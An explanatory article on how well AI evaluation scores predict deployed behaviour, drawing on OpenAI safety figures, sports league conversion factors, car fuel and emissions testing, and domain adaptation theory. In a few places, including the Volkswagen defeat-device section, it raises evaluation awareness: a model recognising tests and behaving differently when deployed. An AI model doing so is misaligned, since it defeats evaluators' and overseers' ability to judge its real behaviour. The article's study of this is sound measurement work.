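# How well AI evaluation results transfer from test conditions to deployment

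## What it means for a test result to transfer

AI developers test their systems before release, and regulators and buyers rely on the scores. In a typical evaluation, evaluators give a model a fixed set of prompts or tasks, grade its responses and report a percentage. Most people who read that percentage want to know how the system will behave once people use it. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of a set of test prompts, for example, they want to know how often it will do so in millions of real conversations.

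If a 5% rate of unsafe answers on a test carried over directly to deployment, it would mean 50,000 unsafe answers per million, but that estimate can be too high by a factor of several hundred. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives both test and deployment rates for several GPT-5 series models. The test prompts came from real conversations in which models had already misbehaved. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of the test prompts about self-harm, while its rate of such answers in ChatGPT traffic was 56 per million replies. For sexual content, the test rate was almost the same, at 5.4%, but the rate in ChatGPT traffic was 694 per million.

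Much of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI picked them because they cause trouble, which is rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language companion to the study, counts this among the *selection biases* of traditional tests, meaning errors that come from looking at unrepresentative cases.

The figure for real use is a *prevalence*, meaning how often a behaviour occurs per unit of use, so it depends on the unit chosen. If conversations have ten replies each and the unsafe replies are spread across different conversations, 5.6 per 100,000 replies becomes about 56 per 100,000 conversations. The measurement also has gaps, because Williams and colleagues counted with an automated grader (another model, with instructions on what to flag) and only in conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data.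 They left out enterprise customers, programmatic access and anything with a file attached.

### What differs between a test and real use

The *test condition* is the setting of an evaluation: its inputs, tools, instructions, graders and stakes. The *deployment condition* is the setting in which people really use the system, inside or outside the company that built it.

Test conditions and deployment can differ in almost every way. Users send inputs that no test writer thought of, and they connect the model to tools, such as web search, that the evaluation left out. Tests are scored against an answer key, but in deployment the only person checking an answer may be a customer who never notices the error. Errors in deployment can also have consequences that test errors don't, such as injury to a hospital patient. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to see everything a model can do, whereas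 the public product runs with them on.

Conversation length also affects whether a result transfers. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with three open-weight models (which anyone can download) and two harmful objectives. The models mostly responded safely on the first turn, but the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% as the conversations went on. The experiment was small and the simulated user was hostile throughout, so 15% is no guide to a typical conversation. Still, the results suggest that a test of single messages can miss most of what happens later.

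In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat deployed behaviour as a function B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and C is the context (users, task, oversight). They give the example of two medical products that run on the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two products behave differently, and no test of the model alone could distinguish them. The logic is hard to dispute, but how much it matters in practice depends on how strongly S and C affect behaviour, which a thought experiment can't establish.

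Some researchers borrow a term from measurement theory and call this problem *external validity*. Whether a flaw in a test counts as a problem of external validity depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on how much text an agent may produce. If the score is meant to describe the model's ability, a cap that cuts the agent off early makes the measurement itself invalid. If the score is meant to describe only how the model performs under that cap, the measurement is valid, and the remaining question is whether the customer will run the model under the same cap.

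Statistical theory can guarantee a narrower kind of transfer, from a test set to new cases drawn from the same source. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions that together let a test score estimate the error on those new cases: the test data are independent of the model, each test case is drawn independently from one fixed source, and there are enough test cases. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in its *New Report* of February 2026. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because the benchmark is only a sample of those questions. Neither measure covers questions of a different sort.

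*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system received in training or testing and those it receives later. Data from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution* (ID), and data from a different source are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays, more X-rays from that hospital are ID, and those from another hospital with a different scanner are OOD. The distinction is less clear for large language models, which are trained on a large part of the web. For these models, the shift that matters is often a change in the mix of requests.

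### Level, rank and direction

A test result can transfer in a strong sense or in weaker ones. *Level transfer* means the test predicts the size of the figure in deployment. *Rank transfer* means it predicts how systems rank, from best to worst. *Direction transfer* means it predicts only whether a figure will rise or fall, for instance when a new version replaces an old one. The numbers below are invented.

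| Model | Unsafe answers in the test | Unsafe answers in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4 per 100,000 |
| B | 5% | 9 per 100,000 |
| C | 10% | 60 per 100,000 |

Here the ranking carries over from the test to real use, but the levels do not. C's test score is twice B's, yet its real rate is almost seven times B's. No single multiplier converts the test scores into real rates, because the real rate is 1/500 of the test score for A and about 1/170 for C.

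The direction of a change also transfers, as long as users keep asking for the same things. If model A gives fewer unsafe answers than model B in testing, a company that replaces B with A should then expect fewer in deployment. A rise or fall after release reflects both the new model and any change in traffic. In the OpenAI study, the unsafe score on sexual content in testing rose from 5.4% to 6.6% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in deployment fell from 69.4 to 53.0 per 100,000.

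A developer choosing between A and B at the same price needs only their order. If A costs three times as much, the developer also needs their levels, to work out how many unsafe answers the extra money prevents. Levels are also needed to check a system against a risk threshold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers specific action when a system exceeds it. If the company has promised to stay below 20 unsafe answers per 100,000, A and B pass and C fails, but nobody could have worked that out from the test column, because all three could pass or all three could fail even when the test ranks them perfectly.

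Rankings do seem to transfer more reliably than scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested whether a subset of tasks can stand in for a whole benchmark, using eight benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools over many steps). The best rank correlations between predicted and actual order, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 across the different ways of splitting the data. R², the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for, fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents to be predicted ran on unfamiliar scaffolding, and to 0.54 under random splits. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² went below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every agent, while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

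Image classification shows the same pattern. Freiesleben and Zezulka review a case in which researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test with new pictures. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new test but ranked in the same order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a leaderboard by its *predictive validity*, the correlation between systems' ranks on the test and their ranks outside it.

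Ndzomga's results call for caution for two reasons. First, the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark they predict, and predicting a deployment is much harder. Second, a high correlation across systems of widely varying ability can hide errors in ranking the best ones. On a stricter measure of agreement, Ndzomga's lowest figure corresponds to 90% of pairs in the right order. The other 10% are probably closely matched pairs, which buyers find hardest to choose between.

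### Can it, and will it?

Capability scores measure whether a system can do something, while safety scores usually measure whether it will, and how often. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a system can do from what it "tends" to do. The technical word for such a tendency is *propensity*.

The mix of inputs matters more for propensities, and simple arithmetic shows why. Divide real traffic into kinds of request. If kind *k* makes up a share *w* of the traffic, and the model responds unsafely to a fraction *p* of it, the overall prevalence is

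r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 5% of hard prompts and never to anything else. If one real prompt in 1,000 is hard, the prevalence of unsafe responses is 5 per 100,000 prompts. If one in 100 is hard, it is 50 per 100,000. The model and its test score are the same in both cases. Even a perfect measurement of *p*, the rate of unsafe responses to each kind of prompt, gives an evaluator no information about *w*, the share of each kind in deployment.

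An average capability score depends on the mix too, since a test full of easy questions flatters everyone. But capability has a structure that helps. In item response theory, the branch of psychology behind many school tests, the chance of success on a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the task's difficulty and a how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More ability always helps. Someone who has estimated θ on one set of tasks, and can judge the difficulty of new ones, has a basis for prediction even if the new set is much harder.

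*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that propensities lack this one-way structure. Too little caution about risk makes an agent reckless, too much paralyses it, and the right amount varies with the task. The researchers therefore replace the single rising curve with one that is high inside an "ideal band" and low on either side. They criticise ordinary propensity tests for collapsing everything into one average that shifts with the benchmark's mix of situations. Their own estimates from one benchmark did predict behaviour on held-out tasks, but they had deliberately pushed the models towards a trait and used easy multiple-choice questions.

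A model that fails a capability test may still be able to do the task. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan notes that only after GPT-3's release did people discover chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. It brought large and unexpected gains on many tasks, so tests run before the discovery had understated what users would eventually get out of the model.

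### Translation factors

A *translation factor* is a number or fitted formula that converts a result in one setting into the result to expect in another. The simplest kind is a ratio, like those that sports analysts use to convert a player's scoring in one league into another. For GPT-5 and self-harm, dividing 5.6 per 100,000 by 5.1% gives a factor of about 0.0011. A fitted line is more flexible. Williams and colleagues used one as a baseline to compare their own forecasts with:

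log q = α log x + β

x is the unsafe rate on the test prompts, q is the unsafe rate in real use, and α and β come from earlier models. If α is 1, q is a constant multiple of x. If α is between 0 and 1, q changes proportionally less than x.

Any translation factor requires measurements of the same systems in both test and deployment, and the relation between the two settings must stay stable for new systems.

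Measuring the same systems in both testing and deployment is difficult. Only a released model has a record in public use, and usually only its developer can see that record. A model that does badly enough in testing may never be released, so the models with both results are the ones that passed, which creates selection bias among models as well as among prompts.

Stability is harder still, and the OpenAI figures show that it can hold for one category of content and fail for another. GPT-5.4 scored 1.3% on the self-harm prompts. Applying GPT-5's ratio to that score predicts a real rate of 1.4 per 100,000. A line fitted to the published rates of the three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, has an α of roughly 0.14 and predicts about 4.4. The real rate was 3.7, much closer to the line's prediction than to the ratio's. For sexual content, the same procedure gives a line that slopes the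 wrong way, so that worse test scores predict lower real rates. It predicts about 54 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 110. Three models are very few for fitting a line with two free parameters, and nothing in the fit itself would have shown which of the two categories to trust.

Scaffolding can also disrupt the relation between test results and deployment behavior. Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four scaffolds on three models and had raters score 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold was in use. A scaffold that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. A correction worked out on one model may therefore not apply to another.

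Evidence on whether a score in one setting can be converted into a score in another comes from several fields with complementary strengths. In sport, the same players can be compared across leagues when they move, but teams don't pick those players at random. Theoretical work gives exact conditions under which a score in one setting determines the score in another, but doesn't show that any real pair of settings meets them. With image classifiers, researchers can test many models on both sides of a shift and check whether the scores follow a linear relationship, though the tasks are much simpler than a conversation. There are many comparisons between language-model benchmarks, but they compare tests only with other tests. Chan argues that someone who can't predict the results of further tests probably can't predict real behaviour either. Being able to predict further tests doesn't establish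 that someone can predict real behaviour, however. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats its mildest check in much the same way, with a failure counting heavily and a pass counting for little.

Trials with real users and forecasts checked against production traffic, such as OpenAI's, come closest to answering the opening question. Trials are slow, and the forecasts need private data and failures common enough to count. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. Incidents reveal some of the rarer failures but not how often they happen, because nobody has counted the cases where nothing went wrong. All the evidence from language models is harder to interpret if a model can recognise a test, because that alone may make it behave differently in testing and in deployment.

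## How sport and car testing convert results between settings

Sports analysts have spent forty years converting scores from one setting into scores for another, starting with baseball. North America has two major leagues, with minor leagues below them that run from Triple-A at the top down through Double-A, High-A and others. Before a team promotes a minor-league player, it wants to know what his record would equate to in the major leagues. In 1985 the baseball writer Bill James set out a method for calculating this and called the results *major league equivalencies* (MLEs). About twenty years later Gabriel Desjardins applied the idea to ice hockey, and Rob Vollman later published updated lists of conversion factors. Hockey analysts use the label NHLe, short for equivalency in the National Hockey League (NHL), the sport's strongest league.

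*A Theoretical Blueprint for Improving MLEs*, by Dave Allen and Kevin Tenenbaum in The Hardball Times, compares an equivalency to an exchange rate. An equivalency restates what a player did in one league in terms of another, and is not a forecast of next season. People still use equivalencies to forecast, and analysts have tested them as forecasts.

### Building a factor

To calculate a conversion factor between two leagues, analysts find players who appeared in both within a short period. They divide those players' scoring rate in the stronger league by their rate in the weaker one, averaging over all the players. In hockey, the rate is usually points per game, where a point is a goal or an assist. Analysts then multiply a newcomer's rate in the weaker league by the factor to predict the newcomer's rate in the stronger one. If the players who moved averaged 1.0 points a game in the weaker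 league and 0.4 in the NHL, the factor is 0.4, and a newcomer who averaged 0.9 should score about 0.36 points a game in the NHL.

The method compares the same players' results in different leagues. League averages alone reveal little about which league is harder, because weak players can score freely against weak opponents. The baseball analyst Tom Tango reasons in *League Equivalency* (Tangotiger, 2003) that when one player appears in both leagues, the input is the same, so the change in output measures the difference between the environments. This assumes that the player hasn't changed and that his record in the first league is a fair measure of how good he was. Most problems with translation factors come from those two assumptions.

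Jimmy Vesey, for example, moved from Harvard to the NHL in 2016. In his last college season, he scored 46 points in 33 games, or 1.39 a game. A published factor for converting scoring rates in Harvard's conference, the group of colleges it plays in, to NHL rates was 0.23. Multiplying the two gives 0.32 points a game, or 26 over the NHL's 82-game season. Vesey scored 27 points in his first year with the New York Rangers.

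That match was partly luck, because published factors for American college hockey differ widely. Bacon (2021), in *NHL Equivalency (NHLe) and Prospect Projection Models*, gives a factor of 0.194 for all the colleges together, which would have predicted 22 points for Vesey. Bader (2014), in *An Argument for NHLe*, also treats the colleges as one group but uses 0.41, about twice as high, which would have predicted 47.

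Baseball conversions usually adjust for playing conditions separately from the strength of the opposition. Szymborski's *How to Calculate MLEs* compares two minor leaguers from 1997. Paul Konerko batted .323 for Albuquerque, getting a hit in 32.3% of his official turns at bat, and Danny Clyburn batted .300 for Rochester. But runs came easily in Albuquerque's park and league, at about 12.6 a game against 9.9 in the major league used for comparison. Szymborski multiplies Konerko's output by 0.78 to adjust for that difference, then reduces it by another 18% for the weaker opposition, giving a combined factor of 0.64. Clyburn's combined factor is 0.83. After a further adjustment for the major-league parks, Konerko's average becomes .248 and Clyburn's .272, which reverses their order. Szymborski still prefers Konerko as a long-term bet because Konerko was 21 and Clyburn was 23.

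### Leagues that share no players

Nobody goes straight from a Swedish under-18 league to the NHL, so analysts can't measure a conversion ratio between the two directly. Instead, they multiply the ratios for the moves players do make. If players who move from league A to league B keep half their scoring, and players who move from league B to the NHL keep a fifth of theirs, a point in league A is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 NHL points.

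CJ Turtoro's *network* version, which Bacon adapted, averages many chains. Each chain's weight is the number of moves in its least-used link, halved once for every link in the chain. Bacon illustrates it with three chains from the KHL, the top Russian league. One of them runs through the AHL, the main league below the NHL.

| Route | Factor | Moves in thinnest link | Links | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
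| KHL → AHL → NHL | 0.63 | 65 | 2 | 16.25 |
| KHL → NHL | 0.83 | 26 | 1 | 13 |
| KHL → Belarus → World Juniors → NHL | 0.85 | 56 | 3 | 7 |

The weighted average is 0.74. Bacon's final version allows up to eleven routes per league and arrives at 0.772.

Different routes can give very different factors for a league far from the NHL. For that Swedish under-18 league, one route through two other Swedish leagues gives about 0.012, while Bacon's final factor is 0.038, more than three times as high. The route makes some difference even for leagues close to the NHL. In *Rethinking NHLe*, Chatel (2023) gets 0.52 for Sweden's top league by way of the AHL and 0.53 by way of the KHL, but more than 0.6 from players who went directly to the NHL, who were better players.

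Chaining also multiplies errors. If each of three links is 10% too low, the product is 27% too low. Brian Cartwright looked for this effect in a 2009 article for Baseball Prospectus, using 368 rookies who reached the majors between 2003 and 2008. Chaining up from High-A, with all available players, gave a home-run factor of 0.73. Comparing the rookies' High-A and major-league records directly gave 1.08, meaning they hit home runs at a higher rate in the majors, because they had grown stronger in the years between. The direct factors came much closer to the rookies' actual major-league results, with a combined error of 1.10 from High-A, against 1.58 for the chain.

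The test favored the direct method, though, because Cartwright had derived the direct factors from the same 368 players, all of whom had reached the majors. Restricting the chain to regular players who eventually reached the majors had already cut its error to 1.34. Allen and Tenenbaum object that direct factors will be too optimistic for a prospect whom the team is unsure about promoting. That seems right, because Cartwright's factors estimate how a player will do *if* he reaches the majors, which is not what a team needs to know when deciding whether to promote him.

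### How well the conversions predict

Early conversions of minor-league baseball records predicted major-league performance well. James compared 30 players' converted minor-league records, mostly from 1983, with their major-league records in 1984. In the passage that Szymborski quotes, the converted batting averages were off by an average of .025, the same as the normal year-to-year change in an established major leaguer's average. By James's count, 29 of the 30 players performed consistently with their converted records.

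A larger check from the late 1990s, Baseball Prospectus' *DTs vs MLEs*, found much the same for 148 players. It measured the combined error in batting average, walks and power when minor-league seasons, converted using the analyst Clay Davenport's translations, were used to predict the next major-league season. The error was 111, compared with 119 for a rival set of equivalencies from the company STATS. Predicting from one major-league season to the next, for players of the same ages, gave an error of 112. Davenport's conversion therefore added almost no error beyond the ordinary unpredictability of a season's batting, which is very strong level transfer. The result applies to players whom teams had already chosen to promote and then kept in the side long enough to bat at least 150 times.

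Hockey conversions are less accurate. Bacon derived conversion factors from four-fifths of the data, used them to predict the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every record had been predicted. The average error was 0.33 points a game, or 27 points over a full NHL season, and R² was 0.33. Those figures cover moves in both directions between all 124 leagues, including drops into high-scoring junior leagues, and some players appeared in as few as five games. They are a poor guide to the error for a typical NHL newcomer, whose scoring can vary less.

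Bader studied the NHL careers of forwards chosen in the first round of the 2005 to 2010 drafts. A model using the converted score, draft position and raw scoring rate accounted for only 24% of the variation in later NHL scoring. Yet the converted score sorted the players well. Of those with a converted score of at least 40 points per 82 games, 77% went on to average at least 0.6 points a game in the NHL, compared with 6.5% of those below 20. Such a factor is more useful for choosing between two prospects than for predicting how many goals a player will score.

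Some published checks sound stronger than they are. Chatel reports an r² of 0.91, but this measures how well the network's factors match average ratios between pairs of leagues. Individual players vary widely around those averages.

### Lucky seasons and the players who move

Teams tend to promote players after unusually good seasons, which makes the factor too low. Suppose a player's true rate in the lower league is 0.8 points a game. He scores 1.0 in a lucky season, is promoted because of it, and then scores 0.4 in the top league. Dividing 0.4 by 1.0 gives a factor of 0.4, but the correct factor is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Part of the drop came from the harder league and part from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones because the luck in them doesn't repeat.

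The error from a biased factor depends on which players the analyst applies it to. If a player scored 0.8 and really is that good, a factor of 0.4 predicts 0.32 in the top league, when he would score 0.40. For an equally good player who scored 1.0 through luck, it predicts 0.40, which is correct. A biased factor can therefore pass a test on newcomers whom teams picked in the usual way and still be wrong for everybody else. James's 30 players and the later 148 were all newcomers picked in the usual way.

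Players who move down don't cancel the bias. A player whose true rate in the top league is 0.4 might have a bad spell at 0.3, be sent down, and score 0.8 in the lower league. His ratio of 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, is also too low. *Players moving between AAA and Majors* (Davenport, 2025) finds both kinds of move in 3,631 cases of hitters who split a season between Triple-A and the majors from 2001 to 2025. Their overall batting rating, scaled like batting average, was .285 in Triple-A and .243 in the majors. Davenport thinks the gap almost certainly overstates the real difference in difficulty, for this reason.

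Luck may also explain why some statistics seem to transfer less well than others. In one set of figures from Tango on Baseball, home-run rates fell by 36% when players were promoted, more than any other hitting measure. This is possibly because teams call up hitters who have just had a lucky run of home runs.

The usual remedy is to shrink the first figure towards an average before taking the ratio:

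estimated true rate = m + r(x − m)

Here x is the player's observed rate, m is the average for comparable players, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of games. If m is 0.5 and r is 0.6, an observed 1.0 becomes 0.8, and the factor comes out at the correct 0.5. But the analyst has to decide which players are comparable. Allen and Tenenbaum would use the average for everyone at that level. Tangotiger, in *Issues with MLEs*, asks whether it should be the average for players of the same age, or of the same age and draft position, since teams know a lot about the players they call up. If m were 0.7, the same player's estimated rate would be 0.88 and the factor 0.45. The analyst can't settle the choice from data on players who moved. Tangotiger also points out that there is no control group, and teams won't promote players at random to create one.

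Selection can also push a factor up. In one set of published factors, Sweden's second league came out harder than its first, at 0.80 against 0.60. The Leafs Nation's *Re-approaching the methodology of NHLe* attributed this absurd result to a small sample: only four players in ten years had jumped straight from the second league to the NHL, and they were exceptional prospects. Calculating the factors through the AHL, which many more Swedes join, restored the expected order. Because selection can bias a factor in either direction, a standard discount won't correct it.

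### Players age, and leagues change

A player who moves up a league next year will also be a year older, and for a teenager the added year can matter more than the change of league. Jewels from the Crown's *From Junior Hockey Projections* estimates how much drafted players from Canadian junior hockey will score in the NHL at 21. A player is expected to keep 72% of the scoring rate he had in junior hockey at 17, but only 26% of the rate he had there at 20. Individual results vary widely, with the middle half of the 17-year-olds keeping between 45% and 98%.

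Bacon uses only players who appeared in both leagues in the same season. This makes a large difference. Bacon's AHL factor is 0.389, while Chatel, who compares consecutive seasons, gets 0.53. An AHL player with a point a game would be expected to score 32 points in a full NHL season by Bacon's factor and 43 by Chatel's. Chatel defends using consecutive seasons because players who switch in mid-season have short records in both leagues, often move because they are on a hot streak, and need time to settle. The same-season method therefore removes most of the effect of ageing but makes the results depend more on luck. Davenport's same-season figures also show little effect of age, with a gap of 40 thousandths for hitters aged 21 and 48 thousandths for those aged 27. Allen and Tenenbaum propose keeping the longer interval and correcting every record to a common age, using an ageing curve drawn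 from recently promoted players.

A player's role may also change when he moves up. A minor-league star may spend his first major-league season on the bench, and most hitters do worse as substitutes. When Cartwright excluded players with fewer than about 2.5 turns at bat per game, the Triple-A home-run factor rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. Tangotiger points out that the mix of opponents can change too. A rookie might reach base 39% of the time against left-handed pitchers and 33% against right-handed ones. If he mostly faces right-handers in the majors, his overall figure will drop even though his ability hasn't changed. In *Which League is Best?*, Gall similarly criticizes Desjardins's hockey factors for ignoring position, age and team quality, and proposes scoring each player relative to others of the same age and position in the same league and season.

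When few players move between leagues, no correction helps much. Hockey Graphs' *Introducing NWHLe and Translation Factors* concludes that reliable factors could not be built for the NWHL, a North American women's league, after its first five seasons. The sample had 181 players, of whom nine came from Canadian universities. National-team players had also left the league in large numbers twice, so its standard of play kept changing. A later network model, which The IX Sports describes, covers more than 40 women's leagues by linking them through other leagues, but these links can't provide information about a league that hardly anyone leaves.

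Even baseball's averages are unstable when they are based on little data. Between 2021 and 2025, Davenport's average gap was 14 thousandths for Toronto's hitters and 61 thousandths for Colorado's. Some of this difference may be real, but Milwaukee's good result came largely from two players who had been very bad in Triple-A and were only poor in the majors. Allen and Tenenbaum complain that analysts have usually published conversion factors without a margin of error. They propose recalculating the factor many times on random resamples of the players and reporting how much it varies.

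Even a well-measured factor can go out of date. Triple-A has been steady, with Davenport's gap staying between 39 and 46 thousandths in five-year blocks since 2001. Hockey factors change faster because money and politics lead players to move between countries. Chatel (2025), in *NHLe numbers Updated for 2025*, recalculates the factors on a rolling five-year window and finds that those for the Russian and Swiss leagues are rising.

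A single multiplier also fails at the extremes. Bacon's factor for a Toronto under-16 league is 0.012, so a player would need 83 points a game there to match one NHL point a game. Nobody could score that many, so an NHL star playing in that league would look mediocre after conversion. Test scores that can't exceed 100% have the same kind of ceiling.

### Cars built for the test

Athletes who want good minor-league numbers mainly have to play well, but a carmaker knows the test procedure in advance and can design the car around it.

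The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures fuel economy on rollers in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Drivers got fewer miles per gallon (mpg) on real roads. From the 1985 model year, the EPA therefore cut the city result by 10% and the highway result by 22% before printing them on the window sticker, which amounts to translation factors of 0.90 and 0.78. These corrections turned out to be too small as people drove faster and used more air conditioning. For 2008 models the EPA brought in results from tests of hard driving, hot weather and cold weather, and took off a further 9.5% for things that rollers can't reproduce, such as wind. It also fitted a shortcut formula for cars that hadn't gone through every test. For city driving it was:

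label mpg = 1 / (0.003259 + 1.1805 / laboratory mpg)

A car that achieved 30 mpg in the laboratory was labeled 23.5 mpg, a reduction of 22%, while one that achieved 60 mpg was labeled 43.6, a reduction of 27%. The percentage is larger for the more efficient car because the constant in the formula adds the same amount of fuel per mile for every car, and that amount is a larger share of the fuel an efficient car uses. A flat percentage reduction would have overstated the mileage of the most efficient cars.

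European regulators published the laboratory fuel-consumption figure uncorrected. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared it with fuel records from drivers and company fleets in a series of reports, *From Laboratory to Road*. Real consumption exceeded the official figure by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and by about 39% in 2017. Between those years, governments tied car taxes to official carbon dioxide figures and the European Union set emissions limits for each maker's fleet, which gave carmakers a financial reason to lower their laboratory results. They used loose rules on preparing test cars to their advantage and fitted technology such as stop-start systems, which switch the engine off at a standstill and saved more fuel in the test than in much ordinary driving.

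A translation factor from 2001 would have badly underestimated fuel use by 2017. For a 2017 car with an official figure of 5.0 litres per 100 km, it predicts 5.4 litres on the road, but the typical real figure was closer to 7. The European Union began to phase in a more realistic test in 2017, and the gap between official and real figures shrank. By the ICCT's estimate for Germany, it then grew again, from about 8% for 2018 cars to 14% for 2022 cars. Regular updates help with this drift, but they lag behind it, and engineers can design cars to do well on each new test.

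In September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as speed, running time, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the pollution controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

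Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. All three had passed in the laboratory, but on the road a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Volkswagen Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, while a BMW stayed mostly within it. No formula could have converted the laboratory results into the road results, because cars with similar laboratory results emitted very different amounts on the road. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, raises the same worry for AI, because a model that has it may behave differently in tests than in deployment.

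### Fewer models than ballplayers

An AI evaluator has some advantages over a baseball analyst. A fixed version of a model doesn't age, and the evaluator can run it on a test thousands of times, which removes most of the luck that would affect a player's results in a short season. After releasing a model, a company can also run the same version on any test it likes, whereas the analyst has to wait for players to change leagues.

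The data cover too few models. Davenport had 3,631 matched records for one pair of leagues, whereas the line fitted to OpenAI's self-harm figures used three models. Pooling models from several companies would increase the number, but the companies' users, products and graders differ, much as a college conference differs from a Russian professional league.

New AI models also differ from their predecessors more than new ballplayers do. A conversion factor for Triple-A holds up because next year's hitters resemble last year's and the game hardly changes. A new model may be trained by a different method, run with different tools and attract different users. Its developers have usually seen the tests as well, and may have trained it to do better on them. AI is therefore closer to European cars after 2001 than to baseball, and a factor calculated from earlier models may be unreliable for the same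 reason.

Unreleased models have no deployment record, so a conversion factor can be calculated only from models that passed their tests, and some of those passed partly by luck. If a developer also picks the best of several candidate versions by test score, the winner will tend to look better than it is, like a hitter called up after his best month. Testing it on new questions written after the choice would remove much of that luck. It wouldn't show how the rejected versions would have behaved with real users, though, and a company considering a release most needs the conversion to be right in those cases.

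## Theory: when a score in one setting fixes the score in another

An AI evaluator with too few released models to calculate a conversion factor can use statistical theory instead. Theorists start from assumptions about the two settings and derive how a score in one must relate to a score in the other. The evaluator then has to judge whether the assumptions hold.

### Limits on the gap

The oldest results come from research on *domain adaptation*, which asks how well a classifier trained on one source of data will do on another. They cap the difference between a model's accuracies in the two settings:

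|test accuracy − deployment accuracy| ≤ distance between the two distributions

A distribution here means all the possible inputs with their correct answers, and how often each occurs. One common measure of the distance between two distributions is *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of cases. Suppose 90% of deployment inputs follow the same mix as the test and the other 10% are of a kind the test left out. The total variation distance is then 0.10, so deployment accuracy must be within 10 percentage points of test accuracy.

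Suppose 10% of deployment inputs are of a kind the test didn't cover, and a model keeps its test score on the rest. A model that scores 90% in the test will then score 81% in deployment if it fails on every new input, and 91% if it gets them all right. A model that scores 88% in the test will score between 79% and 89%, so either model could do better in deployment. If new inputs make up 40% of the traffic, the first model could score anywhere from 54% to 94%.

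Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out two faults in distances of this sort. Nobody can estimate them accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary data, and they count every difference between the settings, including ones that could never affect the classifier. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their improved bound is

ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d + λ

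Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the first and second settings. The distance d counts only differences that matter to classifiers of the type in question. An evaluator can estimate d without knowing any correct answers, roughly by training a classifier to tell inputs from the two settings apart. If the classifier can barely distinguish them, d is small.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach across the two settings. Calculating it requires correct answers from deployment, which are usually missing. It can be large even when the inputs look identical, so *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that reducing the distance between inputs to zero may not be enough. For example, after a change in tax law, people may ask a chatbot the same questions as before, but some of the right answers will be different.

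On a graph of deployment accuracy against test accuracy, these bounds form a band around the diagonal, where the two are equal. They give a precise prediction only when the band is narrow, meaning that accuracy hardly changes. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found image classifiers whose out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was well below their in-distribution (ID) accuracy but could be predicted from it almost exactly, because the classifiers fell near a line on the graph. These bounds don't predict such a line. To explain it, Miller, Taori and colleagues needed stronger assumptions about the models and the shift.

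### The probit scale

The line is straightest when both accuracies are on the *probit scale*. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point with a share p of the area under the standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, 97.7% a probit of 2, and 99.87% a probit of 3. A rise from 97.7% to 99.87% is therefore the same size on this scale as a rise from 50% to 84.1%.

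This stretching keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, because every probit corresponds to a percentage in that range. A straight line through ordinary percentages will eventually go above 100% or below 0%.

### A model in which scores convert

Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in a simple artificial world. Each input is a list of d numbers, called features, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The inputs of one class scatter around a centre μ, and those of the other around −μ, with random noise of standard deviation σ in every feature. In the second setting, the centre and the noise change to

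μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The factor α scales the distance between the two centres, and γ scales the noise. Δ is a step of length 1 in a random direction, and β scales it.

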